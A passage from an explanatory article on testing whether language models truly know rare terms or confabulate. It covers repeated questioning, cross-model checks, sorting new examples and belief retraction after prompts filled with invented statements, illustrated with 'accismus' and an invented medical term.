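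Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in training text could cause such errors. For example, a model that had learned about bixonimania only from the planted papers might describe it the same way every time. If an invented term's wording strongly suggests one meaning, a model's guesses may also all agree, as they nearly do for the badger saying.

Asking a different model can help. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than Qwen2.5-14B, consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But those questions were about real facts. When a term's wording suggests a meaning, two models could easily make the same guess, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

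A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer may still know the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tested for knowledge and certainty separately, and found that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they have the correct knowledge. In *HACK* (2025), such confident mistakes made up 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. These mistakes are not confabulations in the sense of filling a gap in knowledge, but a user who sees only the confident answer can't tell the difference.

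### Changing what comes before the question

Repeating a question in identical conditions can also make an answer look firmer than it is. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, first posted in November 2025, tested whether 21 open models would keep accepting true statements after reading 100 statements about things that don't exist. Some of these came from well-known fiction, such as "Snozzberry is a type of berry". Others used newly invented words, as in "Dostab is a scencer". The measure was:

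retraction rate = true statements no longer accepted ÷ true statements accepted before

For word definitions, the median rates were 0.29 and 0.34 after the two sets of familiar fiction, and 0.49 and 0.67 after the two sets of unfamiliar inventions. For city locations, the rates were 0.17 and 0.27 after familiar fiction, and 0.51 and 0.53 after unfamiliar inventions. So models often dropped a correct definition they had accepted when the text before the question changed.

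The models may not have lost confidence in the definitions themselves. After 100 lines of nonsense, it is fairly sensible to suspect that the next line is nonsense too, and the prompt allowed the answer "neither true nor false". Dies and colleagues also varied the familiarity of the preceding text, not of the definitions being tested. Among the true statements that models stopped treating as true, rare or obscure concepts were a recurring theme for 15 of the 21 models. That analysis was exploratory, and Claude suggested the themes, but it is still a reason to repeat a question about an obscure term after different opening text as well as in fresh chats.

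### Both tests on two terms

Accismus is a useful real term to test because it is rare and its form gives almost no clue to its meaning. By contrast, the words in PhantomBench's invented term "levamisole dermatitis" suggest a meaning. The table shows plausible results for a model that has memorised the definition of accismus and has never seen the invented term.

| Test | "Accismus" (real) | "Levamisole dermatitis" (invented) |
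|---|---|---|
| Ask for the meaning ten times | All agree, H = 0 | All agree, H = 0 |
| Ask it to sort new examples | May fail | Passes |
| Ask ten times who first described it | Answers vary if the model is guessing | Answers vary if the model is guessing |

The identical zeros in the first row differ as evidence of recall. Ten matching, correct definitions of accismus are good evidence, since nothing in the word would lead ten guesses to the same meaning. The name "levamisole dermatitis" suggests its own definition, so ten matching definitions of it are almost no evidence of recall.

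For the second test, two examples could be a politician who keeps saying she doesn't want the nomination while her staff hand out campaign badges, and a guest who turns down a cake because of an allergy. Only the politician's refusal is accismus. A model that can't tell them apart can't apply the definition it gave. The model should also produce its own example, preferably an unusual one, because it may have memorised the textbook examples along with the definition. The prompts in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) ask for an example that is clearly valid but not standard.

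The same test gives false reassurance for the invented term. A model can easily distinguish a rash that began after a patient took levamisole from one caused by a nickel watch strap, because it only has to apply the meaning it guessed. The term has no established usage that could show the guess to be wrong.

Each test therefore misses different confabulations. Sorting examples would not reveal an invented origin for accismus, because the false history doesn't affect the model's grasp of the definition. Asking about the origin repeatedly might reveal it, but only if the model invents a different one each time. Neither test catches a model that always calls levamisole dermatitis an established diagnosis and applies its guessed meaning correctly. Asking directly whether the term exists might, since GPT-OSS-20B rejected most of PhantomBench's invented terms when asked that way. If the model still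 says the term exists, someone has to check a medical source.
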